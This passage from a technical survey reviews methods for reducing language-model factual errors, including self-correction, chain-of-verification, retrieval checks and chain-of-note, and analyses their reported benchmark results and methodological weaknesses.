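| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonsenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

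Reviewing never helped without access to the correct answers. The HotpotQA rows are the most relevant to factual errors because the models had no documents and had to recall the facts. They are also the least certain because they cover only 100 questions. After reviewing, ChatGPT got one fewer question right and GPT-4 got six fewer.

The last column is weak evidence that ChatGPT can correct itself. CommonsenseQA questions have five options. A program could keep ChatGPT's correct answers, replace each wrong one with a random guess among the other four options, and guess again among the remaining three if the first guess failed. It would fix half of the wrong answers and reach 87.9%, while ChatGPT reached 89.7%.

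A simple calculation shows why reviewing is risky when a question has one answer. Deleting a wrong name improves a list, but deleting a wrong answer leaves nothing, so the model also has to find the right one. Let a be the accuracy of the first answers, s the share of right answers that the model keeps, and f the share of wrong answers that it replaces with right ones. Then

accuracy after review = as + (1 − a)f

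Stopping when the answer is correct forces s to be 1, so accuracy can't fall. Without that protection, an accurate model has many right answers it could spoil. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on GSM8K, so even if it had fixed every wrong answer, spoiling more than 4.7% of its right ones would have lowered its accuracy.

The wording of the review prompt made some of these losses worse. ChatGPT correctly calculated that someone who eats two yogurts a day, at four for $5, spends $75 in 30 days. When the next prompt said "find problems with your answer", it reported a mistake. Huang and colleagues also tried more neutral wording on GPT-4 Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, asking it to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why. After two reviews, its accuracy fell by only half a point on both GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, or one question out of 200. Llama 2 70B Chat still lost about 20 points on each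 set with the same wording. Neutral wording can therefore prevent most of the loss for a strong model, but it didn't improve accuracy.

Huang and colleagues also argued that some earlier tests of self-correction used a first prompt that was too vague. In one paper, the task was to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts, but only the feedback prompt made it clear that the model had to use all of them. When Huang and colleagues repeated this test on ChatGPT, self-correction raised the share of concepts included from 53.0% to 61.1%. When they put the requirement in the first prompt, ChatGPT included 81.8% of the concepts before self-correction and 75.1% after it.

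The other objection is that these methods are compared with baselines that use less computation. Three copies of ChatGPT that debated their answers to GSM8K problems reached 83.0% after nine responses in total, compared with 76.7% for a single response. But a majority vote over nine independent responses reached 88.2%. The same objection applies to chain-of-verification. Its factored variant takes about 13 prompts for a list of ten names (one each for the draft, the plan and the revision, and ten for the checks), whereas the main baseline in the original paper uses one.

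### Why lists are easier to check than proofs

Huang and colleagues didn't test chain-of-verification. Their review prompt gives the model its whole answer to judge, whereas in the factored variant of chain-of-verification, the model answers questions about individual facts without access to its original answer.

In *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues reviewed the research for and against self-correction. They found that no earlier study had shown reliable self-correction by prompting alone on general tasks. Many of the positive results relied on correct answers that a user wouldn't have, or started from weak prompts. They make an exception for tasks where checking is clearly easier than answering, and their example is chain-of-verification on lists. A model can check a list of politicians by answering a separate, simple question about each name.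 They also conclude that the difficulty is in finding errors, because models revise their answers well when given reliable feedback.

A proof or a calculation also splits into steps, but each step depends on earlier ones. In *Deductive Verification of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ling, Fang and colleagues (2023) tried to make the steps easier to check separately. They had the model number the facts in the question and say which facts and earlier steps each new step used. They then put each step in a fresh prompt with only those premises and asked whether the step followed. They tested this on maths, dates and a letter puzzle. The last column of the table is the sum of the first two, and random judgements would give 100.

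| Checker | Valid reasoning accepted | Faulty reasoning caught | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, whole solution at once | 97% | 7% | 104 |
| ChatGPT, single step with all premises | 66% | 48% | 114 |
| ChatGPT, single step with the premises it needs | 85% | 54% | 139 |
| Vicuna-13B, single step with the premises it needs | 84% | 29% | 113 |
| Vicuna-7B, single step with the premises it needs | 89% | 19% | 108 |

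When ChatGPT checked a whole solution at once, it approved almost everything. Splitting the solution and removing irrelevant premises made it a useful checker, which supports the idea behind the factored variant. This didn't help with the letter puzzle, in which the model joins the last letters of several words. Each step in that puzzle builds on all the previous ones, and ChatGPT caught only 6% of the faulty reasoning.

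The two Vicuna models accepted most of what they saw, right or wrong. If they checked facts equally badly, Vicuna-7B would raise the precision of a list from 17% to only about 18%, and Vicuna-13B to about 20%. This suggests that a small model may be able to follow the format of chain-of-verification without benefiting much from it, but the evidence is indirect, because checking whether a step follows from premises in the prompt is a different task from recalling a birthplace. After Ling and colleagues fine-tuned the Vicuna models on 2,000 steps labelled by ChatGPT, the sums improved to 122 for Vicuna-7B and 132 for Vicuna-13B. Both models then caught about 70% of the faulty reasoning but rejected over 40% of the valid reasoning.

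Even ChatGPT's better checks didn't improve its final answers. Ling and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem, discarded those that failed the check and took a vote among the rest. On the GSM8K problems where the vote was close, the check removed 46.2% of the solutions with right answers and 40.6% of those with wrong answers, so the share with right answers fell from about 49% to 47%. Most of the discarded solutions with right answers did contain faulty reasoning, so the check was often correct. But a solution can reach the right answer through a faulty step, and discarding it doesn't help a user who only wants the answer.

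### Checking against outside evidence

A check that uses a search engine or database doesn't depend only on the model's memory. If the documents are relevant and accurate, the model can catch mistakes that it would otherwise repeat. It can also replace a wrong answer with a correct one that it never stored, which raises f in the formula for single answers. With the chemical database used by Polat and colleagues, the model did both.

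Ding and colleagues developed a method called Rowen that uses search only when the model's answers seem unreliable. ChatGPT first answers the question with chain-of-thought. It then writes six rewordings of the question and answers each in English and in Chinese, and a second model, Alibaba's Qwen-Max, answers them too. If the answers disagree too often, ChatGPT searches the web and revises its first answer. Comparing languages and models can help catch errors that ChatGPT repeats in English, since the same errors may not appear in its Chinese answers or in another model's answers.

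The table compares Rowen with other methods on ChatGPT. Factool gathers web evidence to check claims in the answer. Adaptive-RAG uses a trained classifier to decide whether to search, based on the complexity of the question.

| ChatGPT with | TruthfulQA: judged truthful | StrategyQA: correct |
|---|---|---|
| No added method | 47.9% | 61.4% |
| Debate between copies | 50.8% | 65.7% |
| Factool | 34.5% | 67.2% |
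| Adaptive-RAG | 46.0% | 68.5% |
| Rowen | 59.3% | 75.6% |

Evidence can also make answers worse. Factool raised the StrategyQA score by almost six points but lowered the TruthfulQA score by more than thirteen. Ding and colleagues blame irrelevant material from unnecessary searches, and Factool searched about 12 times per question. Web pages may also repeat the myths that TruthfulQA asks about, so the evidence would contain the same mistake as the draft.

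Rowen searched on only 23% of the TruthfulQA questions and 20% of the StrategyQA questions. To test whether it chose the right ones, Ding and colleagues replaced its way of detecting doubtful answers with others. A version of SAC3, which they describe as a single-language method, led to searches on about 24% of the questions in each set, but scored only 51.0% on TruthfulQA and 65.5% on StrategyQA. Rowen's choice of when to search therefore raised scores by eight to ten points with a similar amount of searching. This advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Ding and colleagues tuned Rowen's settings carefully and may not have tuned the alternatives as carefully.

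Kamoi and colleagues warn that studies of this kind commonly let the model search when it checks an answer but not when it writes the first one, so an improvement may only show that search is useful. They include *Verify-and-Edit* among these studies. Its baseline couldn't search, so the gain doesn't show that drafting first and checking later is better than searching at the start. The comparison of Rowen with Adaptive-RAG is fairer in this respect, since both can search.

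Two recent papers that combine checking with retrieval report large gains, but neither provides sound evidence for them. *Improving the Reliability of LLMs* (Kumar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) tested self-verification with retrieved documents on three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and DeepSeek-R1. Self-verification had the highest accuracy of the methods tested, about 90%, on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. However, the prompt for the check included the correct answer from the dataset, so the model could answer correctly without verifying anything. This is a more extreme form of the problem that Huang and colleagues identified.

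*Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Joseph, 2025) describes CoVe-RAG+, a system for engineering documents that answers each verification question from retrieved documents and searches again if its confidence is low. The design is sensible. The paper reports FActScores of 55.9 for chain-of-verification, 60.8 for retrieval and 71.4 for the combination, but Dhuliawala and colleagues published the same three figures in 2023 for Llama 65B's biographies with no checking, joint checking and factor+revise. The other six figures in Joseph's main comparison and the headline gain of 28% also appear in the 2023 paper. This many matches are very unlikely to be a coincidence, so the figures can't count as a separate test.

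### A side effect on creativity

In *Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?*, Banerjee, Wangsajaya and colleagues (2025) tested chain-of-verification on Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with between one and 70 billion parameters. They found that it made the models' writing less cautious and more varied, although a method that makes a model question its own statements might be expected to do the reverse.

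One test used 199 programming problems with a growing list of forbidden techniques. The researchers measured novelty as the share of techniques in a model's program that didn't appear in about 30 human solutions to the same problem. The other had models revise short stories to meet up to 39 requirements. The researchers measured variety by counting the distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences in a story.

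Chain-of-verification raised novelty in the programs by up to about 12.5% for the smallest Llama model and by 2–4% for Llama 8B and the Qwen model. Mistral 7B's results ranged from a 3% loss to a 2% gain. In the stories, variety rose by 5–8% for the two Llama models tested and by about 2% for Mistral. These are relative changes, so a 5% rise would raise a score from 0.40 to 0.42. Neither the share of programs that worked and obeyed the rules nor the combined score for the stories' coherence and compliance changed much.

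Banerjee and colleagues suggest that the verification questions lead a model to consider alternatives instead of settling on its first idea. They didn't test this by removing individual steps, and there are simpler explanations. The novelty score counts unusual techniques even in programs that don't work. The variety score tends to be higher for shorter texts, which have less room for repetition, and chain-of-verification shortened the answers in the original experiments. The study also didn't measure factual errors, so it can't show whether the models that became more inventive also became more accurate.

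## Chain-of-note: notes on retrieved documents

Unlike chain-of-thought and chain-of-verification, chain-of-note needs a search system, because the model writes notes on the documents that a search returns. Documents can supply facts that a model never stored, but they can also mislead it, as when web searches lowered ChatGPT's score on TruthfulQA. In *Chain-of-Note*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) had the model write down what each document contributes before answering, so that irrelevant documents would have less influence on the answer.

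### How a passage displaces a known answer

A model picks an answer y to a question x from the probabilities p(y|x). Adding retrieved documents d₁ to dₖ changes these probabilities to p(y|x, d₁, …, dₖ), which can favour a different answer.

Suppose someone asks when the US last hosted the Summer Olympics. The model may be able to answer correctly, 1996, without a search. If a search returns an article about Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games, the model becomes more likely to answer 2016, even if the article is accurate, because models tend to take answers from the text they are given.

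The effect is large enough to show up in average scores. Yu and colleagues found that GPT-4 answered 74.2% of TriviaQA questions correctly without documents and 70.6% with passages from Wikipedia. On Natural Questions, the passages helped, raising accuracy from 54.0% to 61.8%. A simple formula shows how documents can help on one set and hurt on another:

change in accuracy = r(g − m) − (1 − r)um

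Here r is the share of questions for which the search finds a passage with the answer, m is the model's accuracy from memory, and g is its accuracy when it has such a passage. The share of known answers that the model abandons when all the passages are irrelevant is u. A model that already knows most of the answers gains little from the first term and can lose a lot through the second.

The search found a passage with the answer for 90% of the TriviaQA questions, yet GPT-4's score fell by 3.6 points overall. If those passages had no effect, GPT-4 must have missed almost half of the questions in the other 10% that it could answer correctly without a passage. More likely, it also missed some questions for which the passage contained the answer.

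Zhao, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Fundamental Design Decisions of Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems*, observed that second kind of failure in Llama 2 13B, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. In the worst case, 12.6% of the test items were ones that a model solved without documents but failed with perfect ones. Their results also fit the formula, since documents helped on Natural Questions even when the search often missed the answer, but on TriviaQA the search had to be almost perfect before documents helped at all.

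### One note per document

In chain-of-note, the model receives the question and k documents. It writes a note on each document in turn and then the answer, all in one reply. If n₁ to nₖ are the notes and D stands for all the documents, the model picks its answer from

p(y | x, D, n₁, …, nₖ)

The notes have the same role as the written reasoning in chain-of-thought. The documents stay in the prompt while the model answers, so a note can't hide a misleading passage and can only add text that counts against it. Similarly, in the joint variant of chain-of-verification, the model can still see its draft.

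Yu and colleagues describe three types of note:

| What the documents contain | What the model does |
|---|---|
| The answer | Notes the answer and gives it |
| Useful context but no answer | Combines the context with its own knowledge to work out an answer |
| Nothing relevant, and the model doesn't know the answer | Notes that the documents are irrelevant and replies "unknown" |

The three types do not cover the case where the documents are irrelevant but the model knows the answer. Yu and colleagues say elsewhere in the paper that the model should then answer from its own knowledge. This case matters most on a dataset like TriviaQA, where GPT-4 knew most of the answers.

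In the paper's Olympics example, the first passage describes Chicago's bid for the 2016 Games, and the second says that the 1996 Games are the most recent Summer Olympics held in the US. The model without notes answered 2016. The model with notes answered 1996, after writing that the first passage doesn't mention whether the bid succeeded and that the second confirms 1996. The notes helped it choose between two passages, one of which stated the answer, so the example doesn't show that notes help a model recall a fact that no passage contains.

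The other example asks what language the first winner of the Jnanpith Award, an Indian literary prize, wrote in. The model without notes gave the winner's name, G. Sankara Kurup, instead of his language. With notes, it combined two passages and correctly answered Malayalam. However, it dated Kurup's award to 1965 in one note and 1966 in the next without commenting on the difference. The discrepancy didn't affect the answer, but Yu and colleagues list resolving conflicts between documents as a benefit of the method.

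### A prompt and a trained model

The name "chain-of-note" covers two different things. The first is a prompt that Yu and colleagues gave to GPT-4 without worked examples. It has five steps:

1. Read the question and five Wikipedia passages.
2. Write notes that summarise the key points of the passages.
3. Discuss how relevant the passages are to the question.
4. If some passages are relevant, answer briefly from them.
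5. If no passage is relevant, answer without considering the passages.

The second is a version of Llama 2 7B that Yu and colleagues trained to take notes. They picked 10,000 questions at random from the Natural Questions training set and had GPT-4 write notes and answers for them, using a prompt with examples of all three types of note. After people checked a small sample of GPT-4's output, Yu and colleagues trained Llama 2 to produce the same kind of text from a question and its documents.

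The two forms differ when the model has no basis for an answer. The trained model's data included examples that end in "unknown", but the fifth step of the prompt instructs GPT-4 to answer anyway, so the prompt omits the part of the design that lets a model answer "unknown".

Researchers have since used chain-of-note as a baseline on other models, including ChatGPT and Vicuna. The published prompt doesn't tell the model to reply "unknown" when it has neither a useful passage nor any relevant knowledge, so a model that follows the prompt will try to answer every question. The model will probably give more false answers than a method that is allowed to decline, but that difference doesn't show whether notes help a model recognise what it doesn't know. To test that, a researcher would have to add the missing instruction and give it to every other method as well.

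The prompt has two other limits as a baseline. It doesn't require a separate note on each passage, so a model can comply by writing a single summary. On a closed-book test, the model has no passages to take notes on, so only the instruction to answer directly still applies.

### GPT-4 with the prompt

Yu and colleagues compared four prompts on the November 2023 version of GPT-4. They scored the replies by substring accuracy.

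| GPT-4 | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 54.0% | 74.2% | 56.2% | 61.5% |
| Documents, vanilla prompt | 61.8% | 70.6% | 56.8% | 63.1% |
| Documents, chain-of-thought | 63.6% | 71.2% | 58.4% | 64.4% |
| Documents, chain-of-note | 63.8% | 74.6% | 58.8% | 65.7% |

Chain-of-note has the best score on every set, but it leads chain-of-thought by 3.4 points on TriviaQA and by only 0.2 on Natural Questions and 0.4 on WebQuestions. Every score is a multiple of 0.2, which suggests that Yu and colleagues used 500 questions from each set. If so, the leads are 17 questions, one question and two questions, respectively.

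On TriviaQA, chain-of-note only recovered the accuracy that GPT-4 lost when it was given documents. Its score of 74.6% is practically the same as the 74.2% GPT-4 reached with no documents and no notes. That is still useful if a system has to search for every question because its designer can't know in advance which ones the model could answer alone. On the other two sets, chain-of-note scored two points higher than the vanilla prompt with documents, but "think step by step" achieved nearly all of that gain.

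The TriviaQA score may have recovered because the fifth step of the prompt explicitly allows GPT-4 to ignore the passages, rather than because of the notes. The vanilla and chain-of-thought prompts do not include this permission. It should matter most where the model can already answer most questions without the passages, which is where the gain appeared. A researcher could separate the two effects by adding the same permission to the chain-of-thought prompt.

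The scoring could also favour chain-of-note. In the Olympics example, the notes mention both 2016 and 1996, so a scorer that read the whole reply would find "1996" and count the reply as correct whichever year the model finally chose. The paper doesn't describe removing the notes before scoring. Chain-of-thought would have the same advantage over the vanilla prompt, but notes on five passages are likely to mention more possible answers than ordinary reasoning does.

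### Llama 2 with more and less noise

Yu and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 2 7B. One answered without documents, one (the plain reader) answered directly from documents, and one took notes on the documents before answering. The tests use exact match, which gives no credit for an answer that appears only in the notes.

| Llama 2 7B, exact match | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | Average |
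|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 28.8% | 63.2% | 28.3% | 40.1% |
| Plain reader | 47.4% | 74.9% | 29.6% | 50.6% |
| Chain-of-note | 48.9% | 76.3% | 32.3% | 52.5% |

The averages here are recalculated from the paper's three columns. The paper's printed averages are two to four points lower than those columns give, though its printed gain from notes (1.97 points) is close to the recalculated one (1.88). On Natural Questions, notes added 2.3 points when the search found no relevant document and 1.2 points when it found one.

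Yu and colleagues then controlled the noise ratio, the share of documents given to the model that don't contain the answer. They kept only questions for which the search had returned some relevant documents, and mixed relevant and irrelevant ones in fixed proportions. At a noise ratio of 20%, for example, the model received four relevant documents and one irrelevant one. The irrelevant documents came from the same search results, so most were probably on a related subject.

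| Noise ratio | Plain reader, exact match | Chain-of-note, exact match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64.9% | 67.7% | 2.7 |
| 20% | 63.0% | 65.7% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 61.2% | 63.3% | 2.1 |
| 60% | 59.0% | 61.2% | 2.2 |
| 80% | 54.5% | 57.7% | 3.2 |
| 100% | 39.7% | 47.7% | 7.9 |

The gain stays at roughly two to three points as long as at least one document contains the answer, and jumps to 7.9 points when none does. The model gains 2.7 points even when every document is relevant, so at least some of the benefit comes from something other than filtering out noise. That part of the benefit was missing on TriviaQA, where notes raised exact match by only 0.2 points and lowered F1 by 0.5 when there was no noise.

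When every document is noise, a right answer has to come from what the model learned in training. The large gain in that row therefore suggests that notes make the model less likely to abandon that knowledge. A comparison with the model trained to answer without documents would help, but the paper gives that model's scores only for the full question sets.

For TriviaQA, a rough comparison is still possible because the noise test kept 7,074 of the 7,993 questions. The model without documents got about 5,050 of the full set right. Even if that included all 919 omitted questions, it must have answered at least 58% of the remaining ones correctly. The plain reader scored 55.3% on those questions when every document was noise, which is worse than the model without documents. The model with notes scored 64.3%, close to the 63.2% that the model without documents scored on the full set, so notes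 may have recovered all or most of the accuracy lost to noise, as they did for GPT-4.

### Declining to answer

Yu and colleagues used RealTimeQA, a set of questions about current events, to test whether notes help a model decline to answer when it lacks the information. They chose questions from after May 2023, too recent for Llama 2's training text. Some answers hadn't changed since that text was collected, so the model could still get a few right.

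The paper states that notes raised the rejection rate by more than 10.5 percentage points, but its table gives 6.1% for the plain reader and 15.0% for chain-of-note, a rise of 8.9 points. Either way, the model with notes still answered about 85% of the questions, most of which were beyond its knowledge.

| Llama 2 7B on RealTimeQA | Plain reader | Chain-of-note |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 15.6% | 13.7% |
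| Rejected | 6.1% | 15.0% |
| Attempted without an exact match | 78.3% | 71.3% |
| Exact match when attempted | 16.6% | 16.1% |

The last two rows follow from the first two. The model with notes had a wrong-answer rate seven points lower, but its right-answer rate was also about two points lower. Among the questions it attempted, the share of right answers hardly changed. By this measure, it declined more often without getting better at choosing which questions to decline. F1, which gives credit for partly matching answers, rose slightly from 19.9% to 20.3% despite the extra rejections.

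### Learning from notes without writing them

On eight A100 graphics processors, the model that wrote five notes took 12.02 seconds per question, about 20 times as long as the plain reader, which wrote only a short answer and took 0.61 seconds.

Yu and colleagues avoided this with hybrid training. Llama 2 spent half of the training time learning to write notes and then answer, and the other half learning to answer directly. Each kind of example had its own prompt word. At test time, they used only the word for direct answers, so the model wrote no notes and again took 0.61 seconds. It did slightly worse than the model that wrote notes, but better than the plain reader at every noise ratio they plotted.

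The hybrid model did better without writing any notes, so part of the benefit must come from training on GPT-4's notes. Yu and colleagues suggest that the model learned to carry out the same steps internally. Alternatively, the notes may have given it more information during training about which documents matter and why. Either way, a user who only pastes the five-step prompt into an existing model doesn't get this part of the benefit, so the results for Llama 2 are poor evidence for what the prompt can do on a model without such training.

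### Later tests and successors

Independent evidence on the prompt is less favourable than the original results. Zhao and colleagues tested chain-of-note and seven other prompting methods with retrieved documents, using 2,000 questions each from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA. They found that all the methods brought minimal gains on these question sets, although prompting helped considerably on code-writing tasks. They also scored answers by substring, but they told the models to give a single short answer, which limits the advantage of mentioning several candidates.

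*DeepNote* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) also uses notes, but revises a single note over repeated searches. The model writes the note from the first search results and uses it to write a new search query. It then updates the note with what the search finds and judges whether the new version is better than the best one so far. It stops after a set number of failed updates or searches. It answers from the question and the best note alone, so a misleading passage can affect the answer only if its content gets into the note.

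*DeepNote* reports gains of up to 20.1% over ordinary retrieval and up to 10.2% over earlier methods, with chain-of-note among its baselines. But DeepNote can search again when the first results are poor, while chain-of-note uses only the documents it is given, so some of the difference is probably due to the extra searches rather than better notes. The same experiments include another case where retrieved documents reduced accuracy, with GPT-4o mini falling from 73.8% to 71.2% on StrategyQA when ordinary retrieval was added.

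Another approach, used in *Towards Adaptive Memory-Based Optimization for Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), is to check the notes with two prompts. With the first, a model lists the strengths and weaknesses of a note, given the question and the documents. With the second, it turns that list into suggestions for revising the note.

*EviNote-RAG* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to teach Qwen 2.5 7B to take notes. The model can search up to five times and summarise what it finds. In the full version, it marks key information with one symbol and uncertain information with another. A small second model then checks whether the last note implies the correct answer, and the reward is higher if it does. For the question of which planet is the largest, a note that calls Jupiter the largest planet would score higher than one that only calls it a planet.

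Dai and colleagues trained several versions to see which parts mattered. The table gives simple averages over seven question sets, including TriviaQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

| Version of the search model | Average F1 | Average exact match |
|---|---|---|
| No notes | 45.7% | 40.7% |
| Compulsory summaries | 43.6% | 37.4% |
| Optional summaries | 51.8% | 45.9% |
| Optional notes with marks | 52.8% | 46.7% |
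| Optional notes with marks and a reward for quality | 54.4% | 48.3% |

Compulsory summaries made the model worse on five of the seven sets. In that version, the model got no reward for a right answer if it left out the summary, so it had fewer successes to learn from. The poor result may come from this reward rule rather than the summaries. When Dai and colleagues added the reward for quality to compulsory summaries, the average F1 rose to 46.2%, about the same as with no notes.

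They attribute the gains to highlighting key evidence, but optional summaries without any marks produced most of the improvement. Adding the marks raised F1 by only one point on average, which could be due to chance because each set had 500 questions or fewer. Training without notes also became unstable and eventually collapsed, so the summaries may have helped partly by keeping training stable.

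One of the paper's examples resembles the Olympics case. Asked who wrote "Knockin' on Heaven's Door", the model without notes answered Guns N' Roses, because a passage repeatedly described the song as theirs. The model with notes found the writing credit and answered Bob Dylan.

Note-like summaries remain in use in 2026. *Where Does Robustness Live?* (2026) builds training data using a prompt with instructions to summarize only the parts of a document relevant to the question.

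### Reasoning models

An instruction to take notes might add little for a reasoning model, which already writes a long text before it answers and can use that text to assess the documents. There seems to be no published test of the chain-of-note prompt on such a model, but related experiments show that the problem it addresses remains.

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave seven reasoning models the same tasks with and without distracting text. The distracting text was a random document, an unrelated chat history or a misleading passage that a language model had written for the question. They removed any distracting text that helped with the task. The table shows how four of the models did on two sets of questions that require combining several facts, with no distraction, with a random document and with a misleading passage.

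| Model | MultihopRAG: clean, random, misleading | MuSiQue: clean, random, misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0%, 81.0%, 33.0% | 87.3%, 85.0%, 37.4% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0%, 74.0%, 72.4% | 85.0%, 74.0%, 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0%, 41.0%, 63.3% | 80.0%, 69.0%, 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 75.8%, 66.0%, 29.0% | 70.0%, 68.0%, 16.2% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro's score fell by only two or three points when it was given a random document, but by about 50 when it was given a misleading one. The misleading passages were created to mislead, so ordinary search results would probably lower scores less. The effect also varied by model. On MultihopRAG, random documents lowered DeepSeek-R1's score more than misleading ones did.

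The more a distractor resembled the question, the longer the models reasoned and the less accurate they became. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the models were checking whether the distractor was relevant. If so, the models were already doing something like taking notes, and they often answered wrongly anyway.

Documents can also disrupt reasoning that would have worked without them. In *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 64.2 with only the problem and 53.7 with a full set of documents added. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, fell from 49.3 to 40. The paper's explanation is that the models often gave up a workable approach based on their own knowledge but failed to build a reliable one from the documents.

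Lee and colleagues ran the closest test of an added prompt. They compared Corpus-in-Context prompting, which is meant to help a model find relevant material in a long prompt and reason from it, with two kinds of reinforcement learning. One rewarded only right answers. The other also rewarded the model for copying or paraphrasing the helpful information into a marked part of its reasoning, in effect training it to take a good note. The table shows averages over the three question sets that involve retrieval, with misleading passages in the prompt.

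| Model | No change | Added prompt | Reward for answers | Reward for answers and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.5% | 27.7% | 27.4% | 29.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 18.4% | 17.1% | 36.1% | 32.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48.3% | 52.8% | 51.4% | 53.2% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that prompting fails to make models robust, but they base this on an average over 11 tasks, including maths and software tool use. On the retrieval questions alone, the prompt raised the largest model's score by 4.5 points, nearly as much as training did. It barely helped the smallest model and slightly lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score. An explicit instruction to look for evidence can therefore help some reasoning models, though not reliably. Rewarding the model for finding the right evidence gave the best result for two of the three models.

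Long reasoning can also make it harder for a model to use a document it has already found relevant. *RecaLLM* (2026) tested this by having models solve a maths problem and then look up the result in a dictionary in the prompt. The test used only cases where the model had solved the problem, and supplied the correct dictionary key when the lookup began. Even so, Llama 3.1 8B gave the right entry only 40.7% of the time with a short dictionary, compared with 80.6% when it had no maths problem to solve first. The paper's remedy is to make the model explicitly retrieve the relevant text while it reasons, which is close to what a note does.

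## The three schemes compared on ChatGPT, Vicuna and GPT-4

The original papers tested chain-of-thought, chain-of-verification and chain-of-note on different models, so their scores can't be compared directly. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2024) compared all three on the same models in *Coarse-to-Fine Highlighting*, as baselines for their own method. They used ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Vicuna-33B, which is larger than the common versions of Vicuna. The models had to spot errors in finished text, answer questions from partly irrelevant documents, and answer exam questions about a passage.

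The paper's own method, COFT, marks key words in the reference text before the model reads it. It takes the names and nouns in the question, adds related entries from Wikidata and keeps only the terms that appear in the text. For the question of which country has the most nuclear power plants, it might add "United States" and "France", then drop "France" because the text doesn't mention it. It weights each remaining term by multiplying two numbers. The first is high if the term makes up much of its sentence but is rare in the text as a whole. The second is the term's self-information, −log₂ of the probability that a small language model gives it after reading the question and the preceding text. COFT puts double asterisks around the terms with the highest weights, or around the sentences or paragraphs that contain them, and the prompt includes an instruction to pay close attention to the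 marked text. *HoT* describes a later technique in which the model itself tags the key facts in the question and then the places where its answer uses them.

### Spotting errors in ChatGPT's answers

For the error-spotting task, Lv and colleagues used the benchmark from *FELM* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023). Chen and colleagues collected ChatGPT's answers to varied questions and split them into segments, most of them single sentences. Six expert annotators searched for evidence and labelled each segment true or false. For example, when asked whether any US president had been shorter than five feet, ChatGPT replied that several had, and added that James Madison was 5 feet 4 inches tall. The first segment is false and the second is true.

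A model tested on FELM only has to find these errors and doesn't answer the questions itself. F1 therefore measures the detection of false segments, although the statistics in the FELM paper call the true segments "positive". Precision is the share of the model's flags that are right, and recall is the share of the errors that it finds. Let q be the share of all segments that are false. A judge that flags every segment has a recall of 1 and a precision of q, so

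F1 of a judge that flags everything = 2q / (1 + q)

Lv and colleagues used three of FELM's five subject areas.

| Subject area | Segments | False segments | q | F1 when flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | 532 | 147 | 27.6% | 43.3% |
| Science and technology | 683 | 101 | 14.8% | 25.8% |
| Writing and recommendations | 1,586 | 267 | 16.8% | 28.8% |

The next table gives the F1 score, in per cent, for each model and method. "Retrieval" is vanilla prompting with reference text added, and "COFT" is the version of COFT that marks single words.

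| Model and subject area | Vanilla | Chain-of-thought | Retrieval | Chain-of-verification | Chain-of-note | COFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-33B, world knowledge | 34.5 | 32.3 | 48.7 | 47.3 | 55.9 | 64.4 |
| Vicuna-33B, science | 25.8 | 20.4 | 34.2 | 47.2 | 59.3 | 70.9 |
| Vicuna-33B, writing | 27.1 | 26.5 | 27.1 | 64.0 | 62.4 | 77.3 |
| ChatGPT, world knowledge | 9.1 | 2.6 | 25.2 | 20.0 | 18.2 | 81.6 |
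| ChatGPT, science | 4.1 | 4.2 | 17.4 | 18.2 | 20.0 | 84.4 |
| ChatGPT, writing | 0.7 | 2.7 | 20.1 | 23.1 | 31.4 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4, world knowledge | 40.2 | 50.2 | 53.6 | 49.7 | 52.8 | 87.3 |
| GPT-4, science | 19.7 | 25.2 | 34.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 77.9 |
| GPT-4, writing | 22.3 | 26.2 | 52.2 | 48.2 | 68.8 | 84.7 |

With vanilla prompting, no model scored higher than a judge that flags everything, though Vicuna matched it on science. With chain-of-thought, only GPT-4 on world knowledge scored higher than that judge. Of ChatGPT's 15 scores without COFT, only its chain-of-note score on writing was higher than the judge's, at 31.4% against 28.8%.

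### Why ChatGPT scored so low

ChatGPT scores low mainly because it flags very few segments. The table shows how many it flagged for world knowledge, calculated from its precision, its recall and the 147 false segments. The figures for chain-of-verification and chain-of-note are approximate.

| ChatGPT, world knowledge | Segments flagged, out of 532 | Of these, false |
|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 29 | 8 |
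| Chain-of-thought | 6 | 2 |
| Retrieval | 83 | 29 |
| Chain-of-verification | about 37 | about 18 |
| Chain-of-note | about 23 | about 16 |

With vanilla prompting, 27.6% of the segments that ChatGPT flagged were false, the same share as in the whole set, so picking 29 segments at random would have worked as well. Chen and colleagues point out that ChatGPT made all the errors in FELM, and that models usually have more trouble detecting their own errors. Whatever led ChatGPT to generate a false claim is likely to lead it to accept that claim when checking it.

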